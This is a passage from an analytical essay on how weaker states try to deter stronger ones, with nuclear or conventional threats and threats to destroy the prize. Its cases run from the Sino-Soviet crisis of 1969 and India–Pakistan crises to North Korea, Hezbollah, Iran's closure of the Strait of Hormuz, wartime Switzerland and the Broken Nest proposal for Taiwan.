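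Chinese leaders therefore threatened a long conventional war. China had about 59 divisions along the border, lightly armed and without motor transport, and a population of 700 million. At Beijing airport on 11 September, Zhou told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that China would treat an attack on its nuclear bases as war and "would fight to the bitter end". Shevchenko described the Politburo as terrified of a mass invasion of the Soviet Far East, where the Trans-Siberian Railway runs close to the border.

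China could threaten to trap an invading Soviet army in a guerrilla war, but Soviet bombers could destroy its nuclear sites and fly home. To retaliate for an air strike, China would have had to send its infantry across the border against tanks, aircraft and possibly nuclear weapons. Some Soviet officials argued that only nuclear weapons could stop such an invasion, and a few wanted to bury nuclear mines along the frontier. China's threat to retaliate therefore made a Soviet attack less attractive, but it also gave Moscow a reason to use nuclear weapons if war came.

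By October 1969, Chinese leaders badly feared a Soviet nuclear attack. On 27 August the director of the CIA had told reporters that Moscow was asking foreign governments how they would react to a strike on China. The same day Chinese leaders set up a group to plan mass evacuations, and they soon had citizens digging shelters. In October Mao and other leaders left the capital, fearing that the aircraft bringing Soviet negotiators might carry a nuclear weapon. Defence Minister Lin Biao put the missile forces on alert without first asking Mao, and his order included a type of missile not yet operational. The talks opened on 20 October, and no attack came.

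Gerson counts the crisis as a rare success for nuclear compellence because Soviet threats brought China into negotiations. *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, an article in *Security Studies*, also treats it as a case of compellence. But China conceded little beyond agreeing to talk, and the two governments took decades to agree on the border.

Of the five conditions, China best met the requirement for a clear line, because Zhou said exactly which attack would mean war. He also offered assurance, telling Kosygin that China was preoccupied with problems at home and proposing that neither side attack the other. China's large army could survive a first strike much better than its missiles could, and a long war would probably have hurt Moscow more than destroying the nuclear sites would have helped it. Soviet leaders seem to have believed that China would fight, but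 it is less clear that they believed it would invade after an air strike. The assurance was also imperfect, because China went on building nuclear weapons. American analysts noted that this gave Moscow a reason to attack soon if it was going to attack at all.

The best alternative to the deterrence explanation is that Moscow did not intend to strike China in 1969 and only wanted to frighten it into negotiating. This accounts for the broadcasts, the hints to foreign governments and the repeated offers of talks, and it doesn't require a secret Soviet decision to attack, as the deterrence explanation does. Present evidence therefore does not establish that China deterred a Soviet attack. That could change, since CISAC's *The 1969 Nuclear Crisis* describes work by David Logan and Joseph Torigian that uses hundreds of new or previously unused sources from countries including Albania, India and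 the Soviet Union.

### India and Pakistan

India's economy is roughly ten times the size of Pakistan's and its armed forces are much larger, but the two have similar numbers of nuclear warheads. Both claim Kashmir, which the Line of Control divides between them. Since their nuclear tests in 1998, most of their crises have begun with an attack by militants whom India accuses Pakistan of supporting. India wants to punish Pakistan, and Pakistan relies on the danger of nuclear war to limit India's response. India's wish to attack is much easier to establish than the Soviet Union's was in its 1969 border crisis with China, because India has repeatedly acted on it.

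On 13 December 2001 gunmen attacked the Indian parliament. India mobilised about half a million soldiers, but its armoured strike corps took around three weeks to reach the border, and by then Pakistan had mobilised too. In January 2002 Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, banned two militant groups and promised that nobody would use Pakistani soil for terrorism. India seemed close to war again in May, after gunmen killed more than 30 people at an army camp in Kashmir, many of them soldiers' relatives. Pakistan tested several missiles. The American deputy secretary of state, Richard Armitage, then obtained a promise from Musharraf to permanently stop militants from crossing the Line of Control. India began to send its troops home in October without having attacked.

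Pakistan had given unusually specific warnings. Early in 2002 Khalid Kidwai, the general in charge of its nuclear planning, told two Italian physicists that Pakistan might use nuclear weapons if its existence was at stake, for example if India conquered a large part of the country, destroyed much of its army or air force, strangled its economy, or destabilised it from within. An armoured drive across the Punjab could easily have brought about the first two, while a raid on a militant camp would have brought about none of them.

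The 2001–02 crisis comes closest to a clear case of a weaker nuclear power deterring a stronger one, since India probably wanted to attack Pakistan and had the forces to do it. But fear of nuclear war was only one of India's reasons for holding back. India had mobilised too slowly to surprise Pakistan, and a conventional war against a prepared Pakistani army would have brought heavy losses. American diplomacy is the strongest rival explanation. It gave the Indian government a concession to show its voters, and war would have endangered India's improving relations with Washington. But deterrence may also have worked through this diplomacy, because American officials rushed to the region partly out of fear of nuclear war. Pakistan's threat could therefore influence India through Washington even if Indian leaders thought it was a bluff.

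Indian officers concluded that they needed to attack faster and less deeply. In 2004 the army began to discuss a doctrine called Cold Start, in which smaller forces would seize a shallow strip of territory before outside powers could intervene. Pakistan responded with Nasr, a short-range missile first tested in 2011, which it says can carry a nuclear warhead against advancing troops. The political scientist Vipin Narang calls Pakistan's approach "asymmetric escalation", meaning that it is ready to use nuclear weapons early in response to a conventional invasion. India has since attacked in other ways, but it has not sent an armoured force across the border.

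In 2016, after militants killed 19 soldiers at an army base, Indian commandos raided targets just across the Line of Control. In February 2019 a suicide bomber killed 40 Indian paramilitary police in Kashmir. Indian aircraft then bombed a site near Balakot, the first Indian air strike on Pakistan proper, outside Kashmir, since the 1971 war. Pakistan launched its own air raid the next day, shot down an Indian fighter and captured the pilot. It also called a meeting of the body that controls its nuclear weapons, and according to South Asian Voices, an online magazine, India reportedly deployed a nuclear submarine. Pakistan released the pilot two days later and the fighting stopped.

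India went much further in 2025. On 22 April gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian Kashmir. On 7 May India hit nine sites, including some in Punjab, Pakistan's most populous province and home to much of its army. Over the next three days the two countries exchanged missiles, drones and artillery fire. *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange* (Kimball and Liang, 2025) calls this the worst direct violence between them since the 1999 Kargil War. On 10 May India attacked several air bases, including one in Rawalpindi, close to the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. A ceasefire followed the same day. The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), an early review of the evidence, says the fighting crossed previous thresholds in its reach, weapons and effects.

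Pakistan's nuclear threat did not prevent India's strikes in 2019 and 2025, but it may have limited them. India sent ground troops into Pakistan in 1965 and 1971, before either country had nuclear weapons, but sent none across the border in 2019 or 2025. On the first night in 2025, the Indian government described its action as "focused, measured and non-escalatory" and said that it had not hit any military facilities. It would have had less reason to say this if it had not feared escalation.

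India may not have wanted to invade, which would weaken this argument. Its aim was to punish militant groups and the Pakistani army, which it holds responsible for them, and occupying Pakistani cities would have been ruinous even without nuclear weapons. Lack of intent is therefore the strongest rival explanation for why India did not invade in 2019 and 2025. It is a weaker explanation for 2001–02, when India's strike corps were waiting at the border.

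Pakistan meets the conditions for deterring an Indian invasion much better than those for deterring an air strike. In both cases, the damage from nuclear attacks on Delhi or Mumbai would outweigh anything India could gain, and Pakistan's weapons are numerous and mobile enough that India could not expect to destroy them all. But the threat is more believable against an invasion. An Indian general can imagine a Pakistani president using nuclear weapons as tanks close in on Lahore, but hardly in response to a missile strike on a militant group's headquarters. Kidwai's examples also left the threshold for nuclear use uncertain, since nobody can say how many air bases India may destroy before it has destroyed "much" of an air force.

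*Unpacking the May 2025 India–Pakistan Crisis* (2026), by the British think tank BASIC, attributes earlier de-escalation to "mutual confidence" that neither side will force the other to choose between a humiliating defeat and nuclear war. But this assurance between the armies does not extend to militants, and India does not believe that restraint will keep it safe from them. An attack such as the one at Pahalgam makes restraint look dangerous and raises the value of a strike.

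India and Pakistan have kept their nuclear forces some way from readiness, and either would have to take several steps before it could credibly threaten to fire. Nautilus Institute's *A Quarter Century of Nuclear South Asia* examines Pakistan's nuclear messages crisis by crisis and finds none that signalled preparation for use. In *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow*, Sood, a former Indian diplomat, describes "rhetorical noise" that makes the risk seem greater, and argues that the two sides need outsiders to help them find a face-saving exit. If the noise is meant mainly for Washington, it may bring a ceasefire sooner without preventing the first strike.

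The Indian and Pakistani governments have since given very different accounts of the 2025 conflict, and *One Year After Pahalgam* (Pervaiz 2026) compares how these accounts may affect the next crisis. Two days after the ceasefire, Prime Minister Narendra Modi said that India would not give in to "nuclear blackmail". In August 2025, Pakistan announced a new army command for conventional missiles. Pakistan would have little need for this command if its nuclear weapons could deter every kind of attack, so the announcement suggests that Pakistani leaders know the weapons cannot.

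### The United States and North Korea, 2017

Giles and colleagues predicted in a 2003 study that the invasion of Iraq would make nuclear weapons more attractive to states such as North Korea, perhaps as their only way of deterring the United States. They thought a handful of simple fission bombs would be enough and saw no compelling reason for such states to build hydrogen bombs. But in September 2017 North Korea exploded what it called a hydrogen bomb, having twice tested a missile with intercontinental range in July. In November it fired a larger missile, the Hwasong-15, almost straight up to a height of about 4,500 kilometres. On a normal path it might have flown 13,000 kilometres, far enough to reach any American city.

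It was less certain whether the missile could have destroyed a city. Its range would have been shorter with a heavy warhead, and North Korea had not shown that a warhead could survive re-entry into the atmosphere. American intelligence analysts reportedly believed by the summer of 2017 that North Korea could make a warhead small enough for a missile. In January 2018 General Paul Selva, the vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that North Korea had still not demonstrated a reliable re-entry vehicle or the necessary targeting and fuzing. Even a small chance of success could matter a great deal. If three missiles survived an American attack and each had only a 5 per cent chance of hitting a city, there would be a 14 per cent chance of losing at least one city.

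President Donald Trump threatened "fire and fury" in August and told the United Nations in September that the United States might have to "totally destroy" North Korea. His national security adviser, H. R. McMaster, said the options included preventive war, an attack meant to stop the North from becoming able to threaten American cities. Newspapers later reported a smaller option they called a "bloody nose", a limited strike on a target such as a missile site to show that Washington was serious. On the larger option, the Pentagon told members of Congress in a letter that only a ground invasion could find and secure every nuclear site with complete certainty.

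Supporters of a "bloody nose" strike on North Korea argued that Kim Jong Un wanted to survive and would not answer a small strike with a large one, because that would be suicide. In January 2018, Victor Cha, whom the White House had considered for ambassador to South Korea, asked why a strike would deter Kim from retaliating if he was so reckless that nothing else could deter him. His objection exposes a contradiction in the case for preventive action, but it does not prove that Kim would have retaliated. If Kim was cautious, he might well have accepted the strike without responding.

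The United States did not attack, and there are at least four possible explanations. The first is fear of a nuclear strike on an American city. The second is fear for South Korea and Japan, which North Korea could reach with older and better-tested missiles. The third is fear of even a conventional war, which would have been terrible for Seoul because it was within range of North Korean artillery. The Congressional Research Service cited estimates of between 30,000 and 300,000 dead in the first days of fighting without nuclear weapons. The fourth is that Trump was bluffing to obtain negotiations. The Belfer Center's *Leveraging the Specter of Nuclear War*, a seminar notice, links his campaign of threats with the Soviet one of 1969 and raises the question of whether it brought Kim to the bargaining table in 2018.

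North Korea's conventional threat to Seoul seems the strongest rival explanation for American restraint, because it existed long before 2017. No American president attacked North Korea after the 1953 armistice, even though the country did not test an intercontinental missile for more than sixty years. A missile that first flew in July 2017 therefore cannot explain most of the restraint. South Korea's president, Moon Jae-in, also said publicly that nobody could take military action on the peninsula without his country's consent. The new missiles probably added to the reasons for caution, but no published record shows that Trump decided to attack and changed his mind because of them, so the case does not establish that they deterred him.

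The damage North Korea threatened, including to its neighbours' cities, outweighed anything an attacker was likely to gain. Its mobile launchers and tunnels gave some of its weapons a fair chance of surviving an attack. Americans had good reason to believe that Kim would retaliate if they tried to overthrow him, but much less reason to be sure that he would retaliate against a limited strike. The North threatened retaliation for so many things, including American bomber flights outside its airspace, that it was hard to tell which would actually trigger it. Assurance was the condition North Korea met least well, because each test made waiting look more dangerous to officials who doubted that they could deter Kim later. He eased this problem in April 2018 by suspending nuclear and long-range missile tests.

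North Korea has since tried to make its threat to retaliate more believable. A law of September 2022 orders an automatic nuclear strike if an attack endangers the command of its nuclear forces. The idea resembles Gallois's and has the same limits. The law may discourage an attempt to kill Kim, but it gives little protection against an attack that leaves him alive and in charge.

### Protection for survival, but not for everything else

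South Asia provides the clearest evidence that threats meant to protect a state's survival do not deter smaller attacks. The Sino-Soviet border fighting of 1969 also fits this pattern, since neither the Soviet arsenal nor the Chinese army prevented raids that killed dozens of soldiers. The 2017 North Korea crisis fits less well. The United States did not try even a limited strike, perhaps because any attack could have led North Korea to shell Seoul.

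Comparing an attack's value with its expected loss shows why a small attack can be worthwhile. Suppose a nuclear exchange would do India 10,000 units of damage. An air strike on a militant camp is worth 20, and Indian leaders see a 0.1 per cent chance that it will lead to nuclear war. Their expected loss is 10, so they strike. An armoured offensive might be worth 200, but if they think it has a 10 per cent chance of ending in nuclear war, the expected loss is 1,000 and they don't launch it. Nuclear war would do the same damage in both cases, but the probability of retaliation falls faster than the attack's value as the attack gets smaller.

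Keeping an attack small is difficult. *Threading the Needle* (2025), an article on conventional coercion between nuclear rivals, explains that the attacker must win something while staying below the enemy's threshold, and that this restraint makes military success harder. Postures such as Pakistan's leave even less room for such an attack. The article therefore predicts that successful coercion of this kind will be rare. India's record is consistent with that, since its strikes in 2016 and 2019 did not prevent the attack at Pahalgam.

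Strategists call the wider problem the stability-instability paradox. When both sides trust nuclear weapons to prevent a major war, a minor one feels safer. The Stimson Center's *Five Key Concepts to Understand the India-Pakistan Crisis* illustrates this with the steps from the commando raids of 2016 to the airstrike of 2019 and the wider attacks of 2025. Each crisis that ends safely can persuade leaders that it is safe to go a little further next time. But no general or intelligence agency can tell a 0.1 per cent risk of nuclear war from a 0.5 per cent risk, and that difference can determine whether an attack makes sense. Suppose an attack is worth 20 to the attacker and a nuclear war would mean a loss of 10,000. If hitting air bases raises the chance of nuclear war from 0.1 to 0.5 per cent, the expected loss rises from 10 to 50, which is more than the attack is worth.

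A small arsenal can also invite attack while it is being built. In 1969 and 2017, the weapons meant to protect the weaker state were the main reason its enemy discussed attacking it. Before the arsenal is finished, D is still low, and V includes the chance to avoid a much greater danger later. If Soviet leaders expected China to be able to do 5,000 units of damage within ten years, and saw a 10 per cent chance that it would do so, destroying the programme early was worth 500 units to them. A handful of vulnerable missiles could not threaten enough damage to outweigh that, so China had to rely on its army until it had a better nuclear deterrent.

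## Threats of unacceptable damage without nuclear weapons

In 1969 China had too few missiles to frighten the Soviet Union, so it threatened a long war instead. Most weak states have no nuclear weapons, and the damage they can threaten is smaller, slower and easier to defend against than nuclear damage.

States without nuclear weapons can still try to deter a stronger state in two ways. They can raise the attacker's losses, for example by firing rockets at its cities, which increases D and is called deterrence by punishment. They can also destroy the prize, for example by blowing up a railway before the attacker can capture it, which reduces V and is a form of denial.

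Slow damage gives the attacker time to destroy the weapons that cause it. Suppose a weak state has 100 rocket launchers, each of which can do one unit of damage a day, and the attacker values the prize at 100 units. If the attacker leaves the launchers alone, they do 3,000 units of damage in a month. But if it destroys a fifth of the remaining launchers every night, they do 100 units on the first day, 80 on the second and 64 on the third, and the total can never exceed 500. If the attacker's defences also stop 85 per cent of the rockets, the total is at most 75 units, which is less than the prize is worth, so the weak state could fail to deter the attack even if it were certain to retaliate.

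### Seoul and the North Korean guns

In the spring of 1994 the United States came close to war with North Korea over the reactor at Yongbyon, which could have supplied plutonium for several bombs. The Pentagon had a plan to bomb the site. In March a North Korean negotiator warned that war would turn Seoul into a sea of fire. In May American commanders told President Bill Clinton to expect 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean military casualties in the first three months, according to Don Oberdorfer's history *The Two Koreas*. Clinton did not order the strike. Former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang in June, and in October North Korea agreed to freeze the reactor in return for fuel oil and two new, safer reactors.

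North Korea was not known to have a nuclear weapon it could deliver, so fear of a conventional war probably explains much of the American caution. But the casualty figures were for a whole war, including a North Korean invasion, and they counted soldiers rather than people killed by shelling in Seoul. The United States also negotiated the freeze, which removed much of the reason for bombing.

Later estimates of the damage North Korea's guns alone could do were enormous. *Lost Seoul?* (2025), an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, collects several, including a Defense Department warning of 250,000 casualties in the city. In August 2017 Steve Bannon, President Trump's chief strategist, spoke of ten million people dying in the first 30 minutes and concluded that there was no military solution because "they got us".

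A more careful RAND Corporation study, *North Korean Conventional Artillery* (Barnett 2020), counted nearly 6,000 artillery systems within range of major South Korean population centres. It estimated casualties in five scenarios from the number of guns, the density of the population and assumptions about how many people would be outdoors, indoors or underground. The estimates ranged from about 4,500 to 200,000, according to 19FortyFive. Another 19FortyFive article, *North Korean Conventional Artillery and Rocket Weapons* (2020), quotes the study's warning that South Korea and the United States would find it difficult to halt a bombardment before it did very serious harm. Timothy Bonds of RAND explained, according to International Business Times, that his team had studied artillery as a terror weapon. Hitting a city requires much less precision than hitting military targets, for which North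 Korea would have to mass its guns and aim them over several volleys, exposing them to air strikes.

Some of the most frightening casualty estimates are so high because they include the wounded. *Lost Seoul?* cites a RAND estimate that an hour of fire on Seoul would cause 87,600 to 130,000 casualties, including 6,620 to 10,680 deaths.

The article's own model gives even lower figures. It starts with 432 large Koksan guns and 432 rocket launchers that could reach Seoul from the right positions. About 70 per cent of North Korea's major weapons are near the border. The model places two-thirds of those in the west, opposite Seoul, and assumes that 80 per cent of them work, which leaves about 160 of each. A Koksan fires only about two rounds every five minutes. Meanwhile, people in Seoul are reaching shelters, and South Korean and American rockets are destroying the guns. The article describes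 a North Korean attack during a crisis as the most plausible scenario. In that scenario, about 2,600 civilians die in Seoul. A surprise attack by unexpectedly skilled gunners kills about 4,600. If South Korea and the United States strike first, between 700 and 1,100 die.

These results depend on counter-fire that nobody has tried in war, and they leave out the wounded, property damage and the effect on the world economy. But even if the model is wrong by a factor of ten, the threat is much smaller than Bannon believed. Suppose American leaders value a strike on North Korea at 100 units and would regard 100,000 deaths in Seoul as a loss of 5,000. They should then hold back if they see more than a 2 per cent chance of a bombardment. If the bombardment would kill only 2,600 people, and they give each death the same weight as before, the loss is 130 and they should hold back only if the chance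 is above 77 per cent.

Deterrence depends on how much damage the attacker expects, however, and in 2017 at least one senior American official was using a hugely exaggerated estimate. The guns may have deterred an attack partly because so few people had checked such estimates.

The lower figures also make it more tempting to strike first in a crisis. If war would kill 2,600 people in Seoul after waiting but 700 after a first strike, striking first reduces expected deaths there once the chance of war exceeds 27 per cent. That calculation leaves out every other loss from a war that might not have happened. More seriously, *Lost Seoul?* warns that counter-fire as effective as its model predicts could make the North Korean army collapse and push Pyongyang towards using nuclear weapons.

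### Hezbollah and Israel, 2006 to 2024

Hezbollah, the Lebanese Shia movement that Iran arms, captured two Israeli soldiers in the summer of 2006, which set off a 34-day war with Israel. It fired about 4,000 rockets, which killed around 40 Israeli civilians. More than 1,000 people died in Lebanon. Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, said afterwards that he would not have ordered the capture if he had known what would follow.

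The border was then mostly quiet for 17 years. Hezbollah built up an arsenal that analysts commonly put at between 120,000 and 200,000 rockets and missiles. Israel often bombed arms shipments in Syria but seldom attacked Hezbollah in Lebanon. At the 2006 rate of about one civilian death per 100 rockets, 150,000 rockets would have killed about 1,500 Israeli civilians, and the newer missiles were larger and more accurate. That would have been a terrible loss for a country of fewer than ten million people, and Israel had little to gain from another invasion. But Nasrallah's remark suggests that Israel was also deterring Hezbollah, so the rockets were not the only reason for the quiet.

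On 8 October 2023, the day after Hamas killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel, Hezbollah began firing across the border in support of Hamas. It kept most of its long-range missiles in reserve, apparently hoping to avoid a full war. About 60,000 Israelis left their homes in the north. Israelis were now much less willing to live beside an armed enemy, so V in the attacker's sum had risen sharply. On 17 September 2024 the Israeli government made the residents' return an official war aim.

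Israel had also found ways to reduce D. Its Iron Dome interceptors, in service since 2011, stopped most of the short-range rockets that threatened populated areas. On 17 and 18 September Israel detonated explosives that its agents had hidden in thousands of Hezbollah's pagers and walkie-talkies. On 23 September Israeli aircraft struck some 1,600 targets, and the Lebanese authorities reported more than 490 deaths. Four days later Israel killed Nasrallah.

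Israeli studies had predicted thousands of rockets a day in such a war. Hezbollah fired about 250 on 24 November, in one of its heaviest barrages. In late October, Israel's defence minister, Yoav Gallant, had claimed that Hezbollah had only about 20 per cent of its rockets and missiles left. If this claim from one side in the war is roughly right, Israel destroyed far more weapons on the ground than Hezbollah ever fired. Wohlstetter had warned that a retaliating force must survive and also receive the order to fire. Hezbollah lost its commanders and much of its communications within two weeks, so there may have been nobody to order the use of some of the rockets that survived.

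Israel and Hezbollah began a ceasefire on 27 November 2024 but went back to war in March 2026. Hezbollah's remaining rockets did not stop Israel from fighting on a very large scale. According to CBS News' *Iran vows to break stalemate in 9-month war*, the United Nations human rights office has since found reasonable grounds to believe that Israel committed war crimes in Lebanon, including the forcible transfer of hundreds of thousands of civilians. The office has also accused Hezbollah of war crimes. Israel rejects the report as biased.

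### Iran's missiles

Hezbollah was also part of Iran's deterrent. Iran could not match the American or Israeli air force, so it relied on ballistic missiles, allied militias across the region, and its position beside the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's oil passed. In December 2011 an Iranian vice-president said that not a drop of oil would go through the strait if the West sanctioned Iranian exports.

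On 13 June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, missile forces and military leaders. Over twelve days Iran fired about 550 ballistic missiles and 1,000 drones, by Israeli count. Israel and its allies intercepted most of them, and about 30 people in Israel died. Israel said it had destroyed about half of Iran's launchers. Hezbollah did not join the fighting. After American bombers struck three nuclear sites on 22 June, Iran gave warning, then fired 14 missiles at an American base in Qatar. Iran's parliament endorsed closing the Strait of Hormuz, but the government left it open.

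The war gave Israeli and American leaders evidence about how Iran would respond to an attack, which they could previously only predict. It suggested that the missiles did limited damage, that the militias might not fight, and that Iran would hold back from carrying out its most extreme threat. When Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, warned on 1 February 2026 that another American attack would bring a regional war, American and Israeli leaders had new reasons to doubt him.

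The United States and Israel attacked on 28 February and killed Khamenei in the opening strikes. On 2 March, Macron described Iran's nuclear and ballistic capabilities as "still intact", according to AFP's *France to increase nuclear warheads, work with allies to protect Europe* (2026). Iran did start a regional war this time, firing at Israel, American bases and Gulf Arab states. By 6 April it had launched 2,108 ballistic missiles and 4,962 drones, according to American research figures in Business Standard's *Iran's missile, drone arsenal rebound despite US, Israeli strikes*.

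American officials publicly disagreed with their own intelligence agencies about how many of Iran's launchers were left. Kurdistan24, citing CNN, reported that about half were intact after five weeks of strikes on more than 12,300 targets, although some were buried under rubble. The Pentagon called this "completely wrong", and the White House pointed out that Iranian missile and drone attacks had fallen by 90 per cent. The launcher estimate and the fall in attacks could both be true, because an intact launcher cannot fire from a blocked tunnel.

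Iran then dug many of its weapons out. In May American intelligence estimated that Iran still had about 70 per cent of both its pre-war missiles and its mobile launchers, according to a New York Times report summarised in i24NEWS's *US intelligence assesses Iran retains 70% of prewar missile stockpile*. American planners were short of bunker-busting bombs and wanted to keep some for a possible war with China or North Korea, so they had sealed tunnel entrances instead of destroying what was inside. i24NEWS's *Iran still holds half of pre-war missile arsenal* (2026) reported that by November the estimate was 1,500 to 2,500 missiles, or about half of the pre-war stock.

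These numbers are unreliable. Business Standard reports that Iran had about 2,900 missiles before the war and could soon have access to about 2,000. But Iran had already fired 2,108, which brings the total to at least 4,100. Either the pre-war estimate was much too low or one of the other figures is too high. An attacker who relied on such estimates could easily have misjudged D.

### Closing the Strait of Hormuz

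The strait did far more to raise the attackers' losses than the missiles did. A few hits may be enough to make a shipowner keep his vessels away, whereas large numbers of missiles aimed at a city have to get past interceptors. A tanker with a 2 per cent chance of being struck on each passage has an 18 per cent chance of being struck at least once in ten passages. Iran could create that risk with mines, small boats, drones and coastal missiles. By May it had regained access to 30 of its 33 missile sites along the strait, according to i24NEWS.

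Saudi Arabia's Ras Tanura, the world's biggest oil port, stopped loading crude for nearly four months, according to Reuters' *Iran reasserts its right to control shipping in Strait of Hormuz* (2026). Fuel prices rose around the world. The US Defense Department put its spending on the war at $48.3 billion by November. That month, the Republicans lost control of Congress after a campaign partly about the war.

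A ceasefire in April and an interim agreement in June both broke down, largely over who controlled the Strait of Hormuz. In late June the International Maritime Organization tried to move more than 600 trapped ships out along the Omani coast. NPR's *The U.S.-Iran battle over the Strait of Hormuz raises risks* (2026) reports that about 100 had left when a projectile hit a cargo ship on that route and the operation stopped. American officials said Iran had fired on the ship. The ceasefire collapsed on 8 July, and the United States soon reimposed a naval blockade of Iranian ports.

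At the beginning of December 2026, neither side had reopened the Strait of Hormuz to normal traffic. International Business Times Australia's *Strait of Hormuz Still Choked as US Destroys Iranian Mine-Laying Drone* reports an average of 5.4 visible transits a day, compared with 84.8 before the war, and says 17 tankers had been struck since early November. The American military says it has escorted more than 4,000 ships through in recent months, many of which may not appear in public tracking data. LB.ua (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Iran attacked at least six ships more than once in October and November. Iran was also suffering badly, with its currency at a record low.

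Iran had the means to do enormous damage and still failed to deter the attack. One likely reason is that its enemies underestimated the damage, since Iran had left the strait open in 2025. The damage also built up over months, and leaders who expect a short war can persuade themselves that it will end before fuel prices hurt them. Washington and Israel also had more to gain, because after mass protests in Iran and the losses of 2024 and 2025 they could hope to bring down the government as well as stop its nuclear programme. But threatening the government's survival removed its main reason for restraint. Closing the strait in 2025 would have risked a larger American attack, but by March 2026 that attack had already come.

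Since then Iran has used the strait mainly for compellence. On 1 December the speaker of its parliament said that Iran would not reopen the strait until the United States lifted the blockade, and that if Iran could not export oil from the Gulf, nobody else would. Trump said the same day that he no longer needed an agreement. The closure has been painful but has not forced him to give in, which fits Schelling's view that compellence is harder than deterrence.

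Iran's threat of retaliation may still be deterring some further attacks. Asharq Al-Awsat, an Arabic newspaper, carried an Associated Press report that Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had asked for approval to strike Iran again that week and that the Trump administration had talked him out of it. Officials in Washington reportedly opposed helping to defend Israel against an Iranian counter-attack. Netanyahu's office called the report false. Israel was also between governments, and Trump was about to face a hostile Congress, so fear of Iran was at most one reason for the delay.

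### Destroying the prize

A state that cannot reach the attacker's cities may still be able to wreck what the attacker wants to capture. The explosives are already in place, so they do not have to get past any defences. The threat is also easier to believe than a threat of nuclear retaliation, because a government that is already losing its country gives up much less by blowing up a factory than by inviting the destruction of its people.

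A threat to demolish what the attacker wants can only reduce the value of the conquest. Suppose a conquest is worth 100 units to the attacker, who expects to lose 50 in the fighting. If the defender can destroy 60 of the 100, the attack stops being worthwhile once the attacker thinks demolition is more than 83 per cent likely. If the defender can destroy only 30, the attacker still gains 20 even when demolition is certain. The threat is therefore most useful to a state that can also inflict heavy losses in the fighting, or one whose enemy wants something easy to destroy.

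Switzerland seems to have threatened Germany with unacceptable damage in the Second World War. After France fell in June 1940, Germany and Italy surrounded the country, and German staff officers drew up plans to invade it. General Henri Guisan withdrew much of the Swiss army into the Alps and prepared to blow up the Gotthard and Simplon railway tunnels. Germany used the lines through these tunnels to send coal and other freight to Italy, which could no longer import enough by sea. The other main route, over the Brenner Pass, could not easily have carried all the extra traffic.

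Germany could already use the tunnels while at peace with Switzerland, so an invasion could have left it worse off. Suppose the freight was worth 40 units to Germany, and conquering Switzerland would add 30 in factories and gold but lose 20 in fighting. If the tunnels survived, Germany would have 50 after the conquest, 10 more than without it. If the Swiss destroyed them, it would have only 10. With these figures, a 25 per cent chance of demolition would make Germany indifferent between invading and staying out.

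Historians disagree about whether deterrence kept Germany from invading Switzerland in the Second World War. Stephen Halbrook, in *Target Switzerland* (1998), gives much of the credit to Swiss readiness to fight. In a 1989 book, the Swiss historian Markus Heiniger listed thirteen reasons, many of them economic, why Germany did not conquer the country. An international commission under Jean-François Bergier, which reported in 2002, documented how useful Switzerland was to Germany as a buyer of gold, a source of credit and arms, and a transit route. Germany was also busy fighting Britain and then the Soviet Union.

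The demolition threat and the economic explanation overlap, because the threat to destroy the tunnels could deter Germany only while trains were running through them. The threat therefore depended on the trade that later embarrassed the Swiss. If Switzerland had closed the lines, Germany would have lost the freight anyway and would have had less reason to hold back. There is no evidence that Germany decided to invade and then reversed the decision because of the explosives. Without such evidence, the tunnels are a plausible reason for German restraint but probably not a sufficient one.

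### The "Broken Nest" proposal for Taiwan

McKinney and Harris (2021), in *Broken Nest*, proposed a similar threat for Taiwan. The title comes from a Chinese proverb that asks how eggs can stay whole beneath a broken nest. The two American scholars thought China could probably conquer the island even if the United States intervened. A Chinese analyst with naval connections had told them that China aimed to succeed within 14 hours and expected American and Japanese forces to need 24 hours to respond. Since military denial was becoming less credible, they wanted to make the island not "wantable", a phrase borrowed from Mao.

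McKinney and Harris's plan centred on a threat by Taiwan to destroy the factories of the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the world's most important chipmaker, if China invaded. Chinese industry would lose its most important supplier in the middle of a war. When they proposed it, China made only 6 per cent of the chips it used. To make the threat believable, they suggested an automatic mechanism that would go off once an invasion was confirmed, and plans to evacuate the engineers. They cited Sweden's wartime threat to wreck its iron mines as a precedent.

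McKinney and Harris call their plan deterrence by punishment, but it would also reduce what China could gain by invading Taiwan. Losing Taiwan's chip factories would make the island less valuable to China, and losing their supply of chips would harm China's existing economy. Other parts of the plan are plainly punishment, including missile strikes on chip factories in mainland China, sanctions, guerrilla war, and letting Japan, South Korea and Australia build nuclear weapons. McKinney and Harris accept that no single part would be enough. They also want Washington to make restraint easier for China by stating clearly that it does not support Taiwanese independence.

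The most serious objection is that chips are a small part of what China wants, so destroying the factories would leave most of Taiwan's value to Beijing intact. China's leaders regard unification as a national cause, and for this reason Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank that also favours threatening severe losses, says deterrence would be difficult. McKinney and Harris answer that the invasion would wreck China's other goals, such as economic growth and domestic order. They may be right, but then the plan depends on damage to the Chinese economy and hardly at all on making Taiwan less valuable.

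Those losses may have shrunk since 2021. American export controls have cut China off from many of the most advanced chips that TSMC makes, and China has spent heavily on factories of its own. A war would not deprive Chinese companies of chips they already cannot buy. Denying China the chips therefore weakens the threat to destroy them, just as closing the Swiss tunnels would have weakened the threat to blow them up.

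The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* objects that destroying Taiwan's chip factories would weaken its defence, because its own missiles need advanced chips, and prefers an embargo. An embargo would be easier to reverse and would not require the Taiwanese to ruin their own economy. But it could not prevent China from capturing the factories in working order if it conquered Taiwan.

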